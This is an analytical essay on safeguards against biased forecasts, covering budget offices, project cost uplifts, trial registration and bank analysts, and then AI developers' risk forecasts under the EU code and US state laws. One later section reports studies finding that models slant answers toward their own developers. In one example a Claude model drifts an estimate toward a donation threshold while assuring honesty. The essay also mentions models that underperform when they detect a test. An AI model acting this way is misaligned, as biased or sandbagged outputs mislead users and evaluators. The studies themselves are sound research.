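In 2010 the British government set up the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) and handed it the entire official forecast for the economy and the public finances, which it produces twice a year. Ministers still decide on taxes and spending. By law the OBR must assess the accuracy of its past forecasts at least once a year. According to a Treasury answer to a parliamentary question, on the website Parallel Parliament, the OBR found that its forecasts of GDP and borrowing had typically been more accurate than the Treasury's earlier ones. The Treasury's record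 in that comparison covers the 20 years before 2010, according to the OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2023). The OBR was judging its own forecasts, and the two periods contained different shocks, with the financial crisis in the first and the pandemic in the second.

Independence hasn't removed every one-sided error. Since 2010, Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) has underestimated growth one year ahead by 0.4 percentage points on average and overestimated it at longer horizons, according to an OBR finding quoted by the news service MNI. Other British forecasters erred in the same pattern, so political pressure probably isn't the cause.

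In March 2024 the OBR forecast that the government would borrow £87 billion in 2024–25, but it borrowed £152 billion, a signed error of −43%. As a share of GDP, the forecast was 2.0 points too low. The Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), a London research organisation, calculated an average error of 1.8% of GDP for British borrowing forecasts over 40 years, most of them made by the Treasury. The OBR's latest *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) attributes the miss to stubborn inflation, high interest rates and the extra spending that a new government announced in October 2024. The OBR couldn't have included that spending because it has to take stated policy as given.

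Politicians can exploit the requirement that forecasters assume current law or stated policy. American politicians have passed tax cuts with expiry dates while saying openly that they would extend the cuts later. The independent Congressional Budget Office had to assume the cuts would expire, so it forecast a smaller loss of revenue. Official British plans long assumed that fuel duty would rise with inflation, but chancellors cancelled the rise year after year. The EIA's assumption that tax credits would expire led to similar errors, although nobody had set the expiry dates to flatter the forecast.

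Better forecasting also doesn't guarantee better budgets. The Institute for Fiscal Studies found that since 2010 UK chancellors have tended to spend most of the gain when the Office for Budget Responsibility's outlook improved and to borrow more when it worsened. Over the 2010s this added tens, if not hundreds, of billions of pounds to government borrowing.

### Do independent bodies cause better forecasts?

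Frankel and Schreger found that independent budget forecasts reduced the optimism of euro governments by over 2% of GDP. They caution that countries that set up an independent forecaster may already care more about honest budgets than others. If so, these countries' forecasts would have been better anyway, and comparing the two groups would overstate the safeguard's effect.

That figure measures how much more the independent bodies helped inside the euro than outside it. Outside the euro, governments with such bodies were about 1% of GDP more optimistic than governments without them. For a euro country with a balanced budget and a normal economy, the combined effect was to reduce optimism by 1.3% of GDP one year ahead and 1.5% two years ahead. For euro countries already over the 3% deficit limit, the reductions over the same horizons were 2.7% and 2.8%. No EU country was legally obliged to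 use the independent forecasts, so any benefit came from giving critics another figure to quote.

Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues (2018), in *Independent Fiscal Councils*, counted 39 fiscal councils, which are nonpartisan public bodies that check government budgets. Two-thirds were less than ten years old. In the EU, budget forecasts were less optimistic by about 0.7% of GDP when a country had a council. After the researchers adjusted for lasting differences between countries and for events that affected every country in a given year, they could no longer show clearly that councils reduced the bias. They found that councils reduced the average size of budget forecast errors by about one percentage point of GDP, or two-thirds, but a difference that large could arise by chance almost one time in ten.

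Fiscal councils seemed to matter more for budget forecasts than for growth forecasts. Beetsma and colleagues suggest this is because banks and research institutes also forecast growth, so a government whose forecast is far from theirs will stand out. Few outsiders have the information to forecast the budget, and a council can break the government's monopoly on it. *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts*, by Frankel and Schreger, proposes private forecasts as another check, since official ones are generally more optimistic.

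After the debt crisis, EU law required many governments to set up fiscal councils. Because these councils were mandatory, they should give a cleaner test of whether councils reduce forecast bias than voluntary ones, but there were too few for a reliable answer.

The best evidence so far comes from *Does oversight pay off?* (Metz, Ulloa-Suárez and Valencia, 2026), which used forecasts from 55 European and Latin American countries between 1998 and 2019. Countries set up their councils in different years, so the researchers could compare the change in one country's errors with the change in others over the same period. For example, if a country's average error fell from 1.0% to 0.6% of GDP after it set up a council, and errors elsewhere fell from 1.0% to 0.9%, the council's estimated effect would be a reduction of 0.3 percentage points. Growth forecasts improved within two years of a council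 being set up, and revenue and spending forecasts improved after four to five years.

This method removes differences that were there all along, such as a long tradition of careful budgeting. It can't fully separate a council's effect from the effects of other reforms made at the same time. Still, the delay of several years looks more like the effect of repeated scrutiny than of a well-meaning new finance minister.

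Governments can also weaken a council by cutting its funding. At the end of 2010, Hungary's government cut almost all funding for the country's fiscal council, which was less than two years old and had criticised the government's budget. Beetsma and colleagues found that newer councils more often have legal protection for their budgets and their access to data, but that some lack the money and staff to do the job.

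### Adding a correction for past overruns

The budget offices took over the forecasting themselves, while transport departments mostly let the promoters of roads and railways estimate their own costs and then corrected the estimates.

*Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared the estimated costs of 258 transport projects when the decision to build was made with their final costs, adjusted for inflation. Almost nine in ten projects cost more than estimated. The average overrun was 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. A 45% overrun means the estimate was 31% below the final cost, a signed error of −31%.

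Flyvbjerg and colleagues concluded that promoters had deliberately understated costs to get projects approved. They reasoned that honest mistakes would fall on both sides and shrink as planners learned, but most errors were underestimates, and estimates hadn't improved in 70 years. This evidence doesn't establish deceit, because sincerely hopeful planners would also err on one side, and they wouldn't learn if nobody compared their old estimates with the results. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, objected that projects often grow after the first estimate, when towns ask for extra stations or engineers add safety features, so part of the overrun pays for a larger project.

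A correction can be useful before anyone settles this dispute. In 2003 the British Treasury told departments to add an uplift to cost estimates for "optimism bias", using a study of 50 large public projects. The following year the Department for Transport adopted uplifts that Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI had calculated from completed transport projects. Analysts using this method, known as reference class forecasting, ignore the details of the new project at first. They gather similar completed projects, rank them by cost overrun, and find the uplift that would have covered the overruns in a given share of them.

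Suppose a promoter estimates that a railway will cost £1 billion and bring benefits worth £1.5 billion.

| Budget | Uplift for rail | Cost | Benefit for each £1 spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoter's estimate | None | £1.00 billion | £1.50 |
| Enough for half of past projects | 40% | £1.40 billion | £1.07 |
| Enough for 80% of past projects | 57% | £1.57 billion | £0.96 |

The railway looks like a good investment on the promoter's estimate and a marginal one after the first uplift. A department that will accept only a one-in-five risk of going over budget would reject it or ask for a cheaper design.

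The Treasury lets a project team reduce the uplift added to its cost estimate by dealing with the usual causes of overruns, for example by surveying the ground. For ordinary civil engineering, the uplift starts at 44%, so a £100 million bridge starts with a budget of £144 million. If the team shows that it has dealt with causes responsible for half of the usual overrun, the uplift falls to 22% and the budget to £122 million. This rewards good preparation, but optimism can bias the estimate again, because someone has to judge how well the team has dealt with each cause.

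In *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) compared reference class forecasting with the usual techniques on data from real projects and found it the most accurate for both cost and time. Individual projects can still run far over budget. In Edinburgh, reviewers of an early tram proposal used the 57% uplift to raise its base cost from £255 million to £400 million. The city later combined and redrew its tram plans and set a budget of £545 million. The line opened in 2014, shorter than planned, at a cost of £776 million.

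Promoters may learn to allow for the uplift. A promoter who expects the department to add 40% and wants an official cost of £1 billion can submit £714 million, which cancels out the correction. Uplifts therefore correct honest optimism better than deliberate understatement. Flyvbjerg and COWI recommended making local authorities pay part of any overrun, to give them a financial reason not to underestimate costs.

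An uplift also works only if errors keep running in the same direction. Rail estimates had been too low for decades, so a 40% uplift was a reasonable guess for the next one. The EIA's errors did not run steadily in one direction, and a similar correction by Kaack and colleagues made most of its projections worse.

### Writing down the test before the result

A medical trial starts with something like a forecast that patients who take a drug will do better than those who don't. For most of the twentieth century, researchers didn't have to tell anyone outside the trial exactly what they expected. They could measure deaths, heart attacks, strokes, blood pressure and hospital visits, then focus the published paper on whichever had improved.

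Even a useless drug will often seem to improve something if a trial tests enough measures. Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one that strong less than 5% of the time. With ten unrelated measures, a useless drug has a 40% chance of at least one significant result (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and with twenty it has a 64% chance.

Clinical trial registration makes researchers name their main measure publicly before the trial, which prevents them from choosing it after seeing the results. The American registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, and from 2005 leading medical journals refused to publish trials that hadn't been registered before enrolling patients. The interested party still controls both the forecast and the trial, but outsiders have a record of what would count as success, which gives them a rule for judging the forecast.

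*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had registered in advance, and 17 of them (57%) found a significant benefit on their main measure. All 25 trials published later had registered in advance, and 2 of them (8%) found a significant benefit.

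Other things changed as well. By the 2000s many patients were already taking statins and better blood pressure drugs, so a new treatment had less room to help. Researchers may also have tested the most promising ideas first. Journals had begun to demand fuller reporting in the 1990s. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out some rival explanations. They found that the share of trials using a placebo hadn't changed, and that trials with industry funding were no more likely to succeed than the others.

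One detail in their paper suggests that registration contributed to the drop in the success rate. Of the 25 later trials, 12 found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the main one. If those researchers could have chosen their main measure afterwards, they could have presented 12 to 14 of the 25 trials (48% to 56%) as successes, depending on whether the 12 include the two that succeeded anyway. That is close to the old rate. Switching measures could therefore have produced a gap of this size, though this doesn't show that the earlier researchers did so.

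Registration does little if nobody compares the plan with the paper. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against their registered plans. On average, each trial correctly reported 76% of its main measures and added about five new measures without saying so. The team wrote to the journals about 58 of the trials, and the journals published only 23 of the letters. The plans were public, but the journals' editors had let the discrepancies through.

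### Separating analysts from sales

Investment banks employ analysts who advise investors to buy, hold or sell shares. In the 1990s the banks also earned large fees for helping companies sell new shares or buy rivals, and their analysts rated those companies' shares. A "sell" rating could lose the bank a client, and some analysts' pay depended on how much of this business they helped to win.

Barber, Lehavy and colleagues (2006) report in *Buys, holds, and sells* that 74% of stock ratings were "buy" and 2% were "sell" by the middle of 2000. Share prices then collapsed. New York's attorney general obtained emails in which Merrill Lynch analysts disparaged internet companies that the bank was recommending to the public. The emails became public within about two years, much sooner than ExxonMobil's climate papers did.

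In April 2003 ten large banks settled with American regulators for about $1.4 billion. They agreed to keep analysts apart from investment bankers, to stop basing analysts' pay on investment banking revenue, and to keep analysts out of meetings where bankers pitched for business. They also had to give customers research from independent firms for five years and publish their own analysts' past ratings, so that anyone could check their accuracy. Industry-wide rules that took effect in 2002 had already restricted contact between analysts and bankers and required every firm to disclose what share of its ratings were "buy", "hold" and "sell".

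By June 2003 "buy" ratings had fallen to 42% and "sell" ratings had risen to 17%. The settlement was only two months old, so it can't explain most of the change. The 2002 disclosure rule probably mattered more, since a firm that rated nearly everything a "buy" now had to disclose that. The market crash must also have changed some honest opinions.

A better test compares ratings of the same company at the same time by analysts whose bank had business with it and analysts whose bank didn't. Any lasting difference between the two groups suggests a conflict of interest. *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) found that after the reforms, analysts whose bank had a business relationship with a company were no longer more likely to rate it optimistically, but they were still reluctant to rate it pessimistically.

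A rule that makes forecasts less biased can also make them vaguer. Kadan and colleagues found that ratings as a whole became less informative after the reforms, judging by how share prices responded to them. "Buy" ratings, now rarer, became more informative, but "hold" and "sell" ratings became less so. Many banks had also cut their scale from five grades to three.

Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller (2017) separated the effect of the settlement from that of the industry rules in *Investment banking relationships and analyst affiliation bias*. The rules applied to all banks, but only some had paid penalties and signed the settlement. At those banks, the bias in favour of clients fell substantially. Analysts at other large banks favoured clients both before and after the reforms. The banks that settled weren't a random group, and after the scandal they had more reason than others to avoid bias.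 Even so, the comparison suggests that the general rules did little at firms that regulators hadn't also penalised and kept watching.

### What the remedies needed

The four safeguards relied on different combinations of frequent outcomes, a common measure, a checker with access to the data, and consequences for being wrong.

| Safeguard | How soon outcomes arrive | Common measure | Who can check | Cost of being wrong |
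|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent budget forecasts | Every year | Share of GDP | A council, if the law gives it the data | Mostly embarrassment |
| Uplifts for large projects | After many years, but hundreds of older projects exist | Final cost against estimate | The department that pays | Little, unless promoters share the overrun |
| Trial registration | When each trial ends | The measure named in advance | Anyone can compare the plan with the paper | Rejection by journals, if editors look |
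| Separation of analysts | Within days to a year | Ratings of the same share by other analysts | Regulators with legal powers, and anyone with the ratings | Large penalties at the banks that settled |

Frequent outcomes matter more across a group of forecasters than for any one of them. A department can correct the estimate for a railway from earlier railways, even if the railway takes fifteen years to finish and its promoters never build another. It can't do this for a project with no close precedents. The Treasury's guidance suggested an uplift of 10% to 200% for projects that develop new equipment or technology. A £100 million project in that category might cost anywhere from £110 million to £300 million, so the correction leaves almost as much room for argument as the original estimate did. In all four fields, the events being forecast had happened many times before, and nobody used these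 methods to correct the forecast of a kind of disaster that had never occurred.

A safeguard can itself supply a common measure. Heart researchers had dozens of reasonable ways to define success, and registration made each team commit to one. Getting each team to choose a measure is easier than getting a whole field to agree on one, and it lets outsiders score a single forecast without a long track record. But the measure has to be something that people will eventually observe, such as a number of deaths or a price.

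Formal independence does little to reduce bias if forecasters lack independent data. *Fiscal forecast errors*, a study by Merola and Pérez of European budgets, found that governments' forecasts were no worse than those of international organisations, which also showed signs of political distortion. A likely reason is that the organisations get much of their information from the governments. Outside forecasters who rely on an interested party's figures can pass on its bias under a more trusted name. Chile avoided part of this problem because the price of copper is public, so its experts didn't have to get it from a ministry.

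Penalties for being wrong had the least predictable effects. They worked when they were tied to the error, as they were for the banks that settled. This also seems to have worked for the Ohio data centre developers, who have to pay for power they don't use. The euro's 3% limit worked badly because governments could meet it for a while with a forecast, and the embarrassment of missing it came later, sometimes to a different finance minister. Trial registration shows that even a modest penalty can help if it comes early. A heart researcher who won't name the main measure in advance can't publish in a leading journal, whatever the result.

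## Which safeguards now apply to AI developers' forecasts

European rules ask AI developers for dated forecasts of risk, much as medical journals ask heart researchers to name their main outcome measure before a trial. But developers can keep most of these forecasts from the public, and nobody has to check whether they came true. American states require plans and reports from the same companies, but not forecasts.

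### The forecast that Europe asks for

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. A company can show that it meets them by signing a voluntary code, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The independent experts who drafted its safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

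Each signatory writes a safety framework that sorts risks into tiers. In biology, for example, a company might put a model that explains published research in tier 1 and a model that helps novices make a dangerous virus in tier 3. For each such risk, the company must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. It can give a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and it must state its reasons, assumptions and uncertainties. A company at tier 2 might put the chance of a tier 3 model at 30% within a year and 70% within two. A forecast like this would be easier to score than most of the forecasts AI executives make in interviews.

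The company gives the AI Office, the Commission department that oversees these rules, an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days. In its report on each new model, the company must also outline how it plans to develop the model over the next six months and how later models may differ in ability.

At least once a year, signatories review whether their frameworks still suit their models and whether they have followed them, but they don't have to check whether the dates they forecast last year proved right. Each company also defines its own tiers, so if two companies both forecast a tier 3 model in 2028, one may mean a model that helps with a single laboratory step and the other a model that guides a novice through all of them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies also choose how much risk they will accept, although they must fix the level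 in advance so that they can't relax it just before a release.

Outsiders may never see the dates, because signatories publish a summary of their framework only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks, and they can leave out sensitive commercial information. The AI Office does see the full framework, but the drafters worried about whether the office could make use of it. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, they wrote that nobody at the office had the job of monitoring the frontier of AI development. They asked for a technical foresight unit and for 100 staff in the office's AI safety unit.

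Companies have some help with their estimates, including a template framework from METR (2025) with a section for them. Signatories and officials also discussed forecasting methods at a meeting in March 2026, including ways to combine several companies' estimates into one view of the industry, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. A combined estimate would protect trade secrets and average out some errors. It would also hide which company was wrong, and if the companies' tiers differ, it would average the dates of different events.

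The group's next meeting, in July, dealt with "marginal-risk" clauses, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. These clauses cover cases where a company considers going ahead because a competitor has released a potentially unsafe system. To forecast its own risk, a company with such a clause must also forecast what its rivals will do.

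The code does little to bind a company that objects to being scored, because a signatory can withdraw at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A company that withdrew would still have to meet the AI Act's requirements in some other way.

### California, New York and the draft federal law

California's SB 53 requires large developers to define the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, but not to estimate when a model will reach them. When they release a model, developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). They normally send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any risk assessments of models they use internally every three months.

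The public can't read those quarterly summaries, even though internal models are often the strongest, because the law exempts them from California's public records act, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). Lawmakers had considered a tougher bill. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, their changes included removing public disclosure of internal risk assessments and whistleblower protection for contractors, and reducing the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. An earlier draft would also have required independent audits from 2030.

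SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish forecasts, but it may discourage dishonest ones. It forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A company is therefore safe if its sensible forecast turns out to be wrong, but it could be breaking the law if it reassures the public while its own researchers forecast a disaster. The state would need internal documents to prove this, as journalists did with ExxonMobil, and a penalty of $1 million is small for a company that can raise $81.3 billion in one share sale.

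New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), it copies much of California's law, including the requirement for confidential quarterly summaries. Its main duties, like those in California's law, fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Penalties rise to $3 million after a first violation.

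New York's law also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can add reporting and publication requirements. That office could presumably ask for dated forecasts without a new law. From January 2028 it must report to the governor and legislature, but only with anonymised and combined information about safety incidents, so readers couldn't use the report to judge any one company.

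| Rule | Must a company forecast? | Who sees its forecasts or risk assessments? | Who must compare forecasts with events? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Yes, when a model will pass its highest tier so far | The AI Office in full, the public in summary at most | Nobody |
| California, SB 53 | No | The public in summary for released models, a state office for internal ones | Nobody |
| New York, RAISE Act | No, but the new office could add requirements | The same as in California, with New York's own office | Nobody |

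Illinois has also passed a law on advanced AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Congress could undo all three state laws. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* on a Senate draft that would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models.

### Who gets to look inside

A forecast of a model's abilities is hard to check without access to the model. Outside evaluators mostly get that access by agreement with its developer.

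| Body | Access to unreleased models | Who pays | What limits its independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | By agreement with each company | Mostly donors | Companies can refuse access or redact its findings |
| UK AI Security Institute | By agreement with each company | The British government | Ministers also want AI companies to invest |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | By agreement with each company | The US government | It belongs to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American industry |
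| International AI Safety Report | None | Largely the British government, which hosts part of its staff | Companies review drafts, but the writers decide |
| Forecasting Research Institute | None | Mostly charitable grants | It depends on public information |

METR's assessment of Anthropic shows that an evaluator can learn a lot when a company invites it in, though the company's redactions can greatly limit the evidence it gets. An invited evaluator also has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, since it will want to be invited again. METR has not charged developers for its evaluations, which removes one source of pressure but doesn't remove the incentive to keep their goodwill.

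The British institute has attracted experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The European code's drafters say it did this by approaching candidates directly and paying far more than government jobs usually do. These recruits know how the companies work, though they may also share their former colleagues' beliefs about where AI is heading. The institute has no regulation to enforce, so it can't compel a company to hand over a model.

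CAISI does similar work in the United States. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Amodei asked in June 2026 for mandatory testing, which President Trump's executive order on AI doesn't require. Making the tests mandatory might not be enough. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a proposal under which CAISI would have to evaluate every new frontier model but couldn't block its release. If CAISI missed a deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so understaffing at the agency could let models out before it had finished evaluating them.

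The International AI Safety Report reviews research but does not test models. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated its advisers, who give only technical feedback and can't overrule the writers. It is therefore better protected than the IEA, whose member governments can threaten to withdraw their money over a scenario. But the report depends on evidence that comes largely from AI companies, and Bengio and colleagues warn that testing has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use. If a model performs badly only when it detects a test, a low forecast of its capabilities would look accurate.

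Standing forecasting panels have no stake in any one developer, but they don't see unreleased models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a poll from April and May 2026 on when AI will beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Among people who assumed it would happen this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. Several company leaders expect comparable systems within a few years. The panel is useful because it asks people to date defined events and can ask them again, but nobody can score the 2050 forecast soon.

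Outsiders can also read what the companies publish, but that has become less informative. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) gave developers an average score of 40 out of 100 for openness, down from 58 a year earlier. The criteria changed and new companies were added, which explains part of the fall, but most companies scored in both years did worse. Companies published many test results, but no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests.

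### Amodei's proposals

Amodei has proposed giving outside evaluators a legal role. In June 2026 Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* asked governments to make developers publish regular risk reports and hire at least one qualified independent evaluator to publish a review of them. According to Quartz (2026), the rules would cover companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. Under the proposal, the government could block a dangerous release.

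In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei called for evaluators inside the companies, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much stronger model to help build the next one. Evaluators inside a company could see the evidence that METR had to leave out of its published report. They could also record what the company expected of a model before training it, then compare that with the test results a few months later. Amodei's outline doesn't include this step, but a regulator could easily add it.

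Sacks's objection, that audits are a fixed cost that large companies can absorb more easily, applies to all of these safeguards. Another problem is that the June proposal lets the developer choose the evaluator. An evaluator who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient, as bank analysts did when they rated their employers' clients. Anthropic wants governments and industry to set standards for evaluators and secure their funding, which would help. A regulator could also assign the evaluator and collect the fee from the company.

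Because there are only about five leading developers, the Institute for Security and Technology thinks a government team could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. That depends on whether the government can recruit good people and whether its leaders would tolerate unwelcome findings. The American officials who count jobs and project energy use have had reason to doubt that leaders would tolerate them.

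### Three dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator also depends on staff to tell it which tests matter and which results look odd. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

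The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. According to Korbak, the company objected to how Korbak had communicated with METR, even though doing so was Korbak's job.

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher whose job is to brief an evaluator can still share more than the rules allow, and a company can enforce a vague rule more strictly against people it finds troublesome. Outsiders can't tell which happened without the messages and the investigation's findings. Whoever is right, anyone at OpenAI who briefs METR now has a reason to say less. The three researchers wrote that they feared the company's messages about the firings had already discouraged open disagreement about safety.

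California's whistleblower rules would probably not protect a researcher who told METR that the company's latest forecast looked too low. SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees who report a serious danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate, but METR is not on that list. The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, and a forecast that looks too low would probably not meet that test.

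The European code also lists the absence of retaliation, but only as one of several possible signs of a healthy attitude to risk, and mainly in connection with reports to the authorities. Lawmakers could also allow staff to report to approved evaluators. They would first have to decide which evaluators qualify, because companies could fairly complain if their trade secrets went to an organisation that can't keep them safe.

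### Forecasts made with the developers' own models

Forecasters increasingly use AI developers' own models. For instance, models from three developers drafted most of RAND's paper on AGI forecasts. If models favour the companies that built them, they could slant forecasts towards those companies' interests, even when the forecaster has no connection to them.

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models favour their own developers. They asked models the same question many times with one irrelevant detail changed. In one test, the user asks how likely the AI bubble is to burst and mentions a possible investment in an AI company. Anthropic's Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI. In another, the user shows the model a post that criticises language models and tags a company, then asks how likely any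 company is to reach AGI with them. Claude models again favoured Anthropic. OpenAI's models showed no bias on either question, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google.

Claude often mentioned a conflict of interest on the first question but rarely admitted that its estimate was biased. On the second, it mostly disclosed nothing. Another test shows how bias can develop during a calculation. A user asked how many spots all living giraffes have in total, and added that a good cause would receive a donation if the estimate was below 40 million. In a summary of one Claude model's reasoning, the estimate fell from 54 million to 52.6, 48, 41 and then 36 million, with repeated assurances of honesty. Each change to the assumed number of spots per giraffe was defensible, just as a planner who wants a rail line to look busy can choose defensible assumptions.

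Many of these biases were small. Betley and colleagues developed their tests mainly on Claude models, so they warn against using the results to rank companies. When they asked coding agents to grade answers from various models, telling the agents to be fair removed the bias from Anthropic's agent but not from OpenAI's.

In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) ran a larger test and registered their plan beforehand. They collected 206 news stories, each damaging to one of seven AI companies, asked 21 of the companies' models to discuss them using 25 different prompts, and scored how favourable the answers were. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI discussed their own makers' controversies more favourably than other companies', while models from Alibaba, Meta and Google showed no clear sign of this. On a scale from 0 (no favouritism) to 1 (total loyalty), xAI's models had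 the highest reported score, 0.15.

The study covered news, not forecasts, so it doesn't show that these models would slant a prediction. Its result for OpenAI also differs from that of Betley and colleagues, who found no bias in OpenAI's models' answers about the future of AI. A model may therefore show bias toward its developer on one test but not on another.

Asking several companies' models is an obvious remedy, but it may help less than it seems to. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 yes-or-no questions with known answers to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Averaging three equally accurate forecasters leaves this share of the variance of their errors:

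remaining variance = (1 + 2 × correlation) / 3

Averaging three models whose errors have a correlation of 0.77 reduces the typical error by only about 8%, compared with about 32% for three people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2.

The 0.77 correlation between the models' errors probably overstates how alike the models are, because errors on yes-or-no questions correlate partly through the shared outcome. Two people who both answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any false belief. All three models also leaned towards "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is firmer evidence of a shared fault. On questions about whether AI will reach a milestone, that bias would make the milestone look closer.

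Spiro found no clear sign that the models' errors had spread to people on the forecasting website Metaculus, which supplied the questions. But the study had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting an effect of the size it measured, and these models are now at least two years old. Forecasters who use newer ones can test for company bias by swapping the names in their questions and running them again, though this wouldn't reveal a belief that every model shares.

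### What a public register would need

Some of the conditions that made safeguards work elsewhere already exist for AI. Results come often, because developers release new models every few months, and evaluators have some access to them. But the companies don't use a common measure, nobody has a duty to compare old forecasts with results, and companies face few consequences for a bad forecast.

A public register of forecasts could supply most of what is missing. An independent office would write the questions, and every large developer would have to answer them with probabilities by a fixed date. One question might be whether any public model will reach a METR time horizon of 200 hours by the end of 2027. Another might be whether novices with access to a model will complete at least twice as many steps of a harmless laboratory exercise as novices with only a search engine. An outside panel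 would answer the same questions, and a simple extrapolation of recent trends would provide a second comparison, to show whether the developers' inside knowledge had improved their forecasts.

The office could use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A developer who privately believes that an event has a 60% chance expects a score of 0.24 if it says 60%:

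0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24

If it says 90% to excite investors, it should expect 0.33. On average, a forecaster gets the best score by stating its true belief.

The register wouldn't cost much to run. If the office wrote 40 questions a year and each took two weeks of staff time to write and settle, the work would fill less than two full-time jobs. With a panel, lawyers and managers, the office might need a dozen people and perhaps $3 million a year. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent more than twice that on federal lobbying in one quarter of 2026. Laboratory trials with volunteers would cost much more, so the office would probably have to rely on trials that others were already running.

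The register would be slow to separate good forecasters from slightly worse ones. Suppose a developer's average score is 0.20 and the panel's is 0.17, and the gap between them typically varies by 0.15 from question to question. It would take about 100 independent questions, or two and a half years at 40 a year, to show that the difference wasn't luck. It would take longer with AI questions, which aren't independent because one advance can settle many of them. A company that regularly gave a 90% chance to events that happened half the time would stand out much sooner.

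Developers would try to protect themselves, sometimes for good reasons. For example, a forecast can reveal a company's plans to its rivals. The office could let companies file sealed answers and open them after the deadline, but then the public would learn what a company had expected too late to use the information. Regulators could read the answers earlier, as the AI Office can now.

Some companies would also game the questions. A developer that could choose its own questions would pick events it was nearly sure of, so the office has to write them. A developer could still train a model on the test that settles a question, or delay a release past the deadline to make a forecast come true. Questions about the whole industry are harder to manipulate this way, and evaluators could keep some test problems secret. A developer could also answer 50% to every question, which always scores 0.25. Comparing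 its forecasts with the panel's would expose this, unless the panel was just as unsure.

Executives could still make bolder claims elsewhere. A company might register a 30% chance that its next model will automate most office work, but tell an interviewer that this "could" happen within a year. The office could print such statements beside the registered figure and ask the company to explain the difference.

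Risk forecasts would remain the hardest to score. A warning can look like a false alarm because people acted on it and prevented the harm, so questions about risk should cover what a model can do before anyone adds safeguards. Many developers might also refuse to take part. The AI Office or the states could refuse to accept a report on a new model until the company had filed its forecasts, as medical journals refuse unregistered trials. That would make companies file them, but a developer raising billions of dollars might still make an exciting forecast and accept a poor score.
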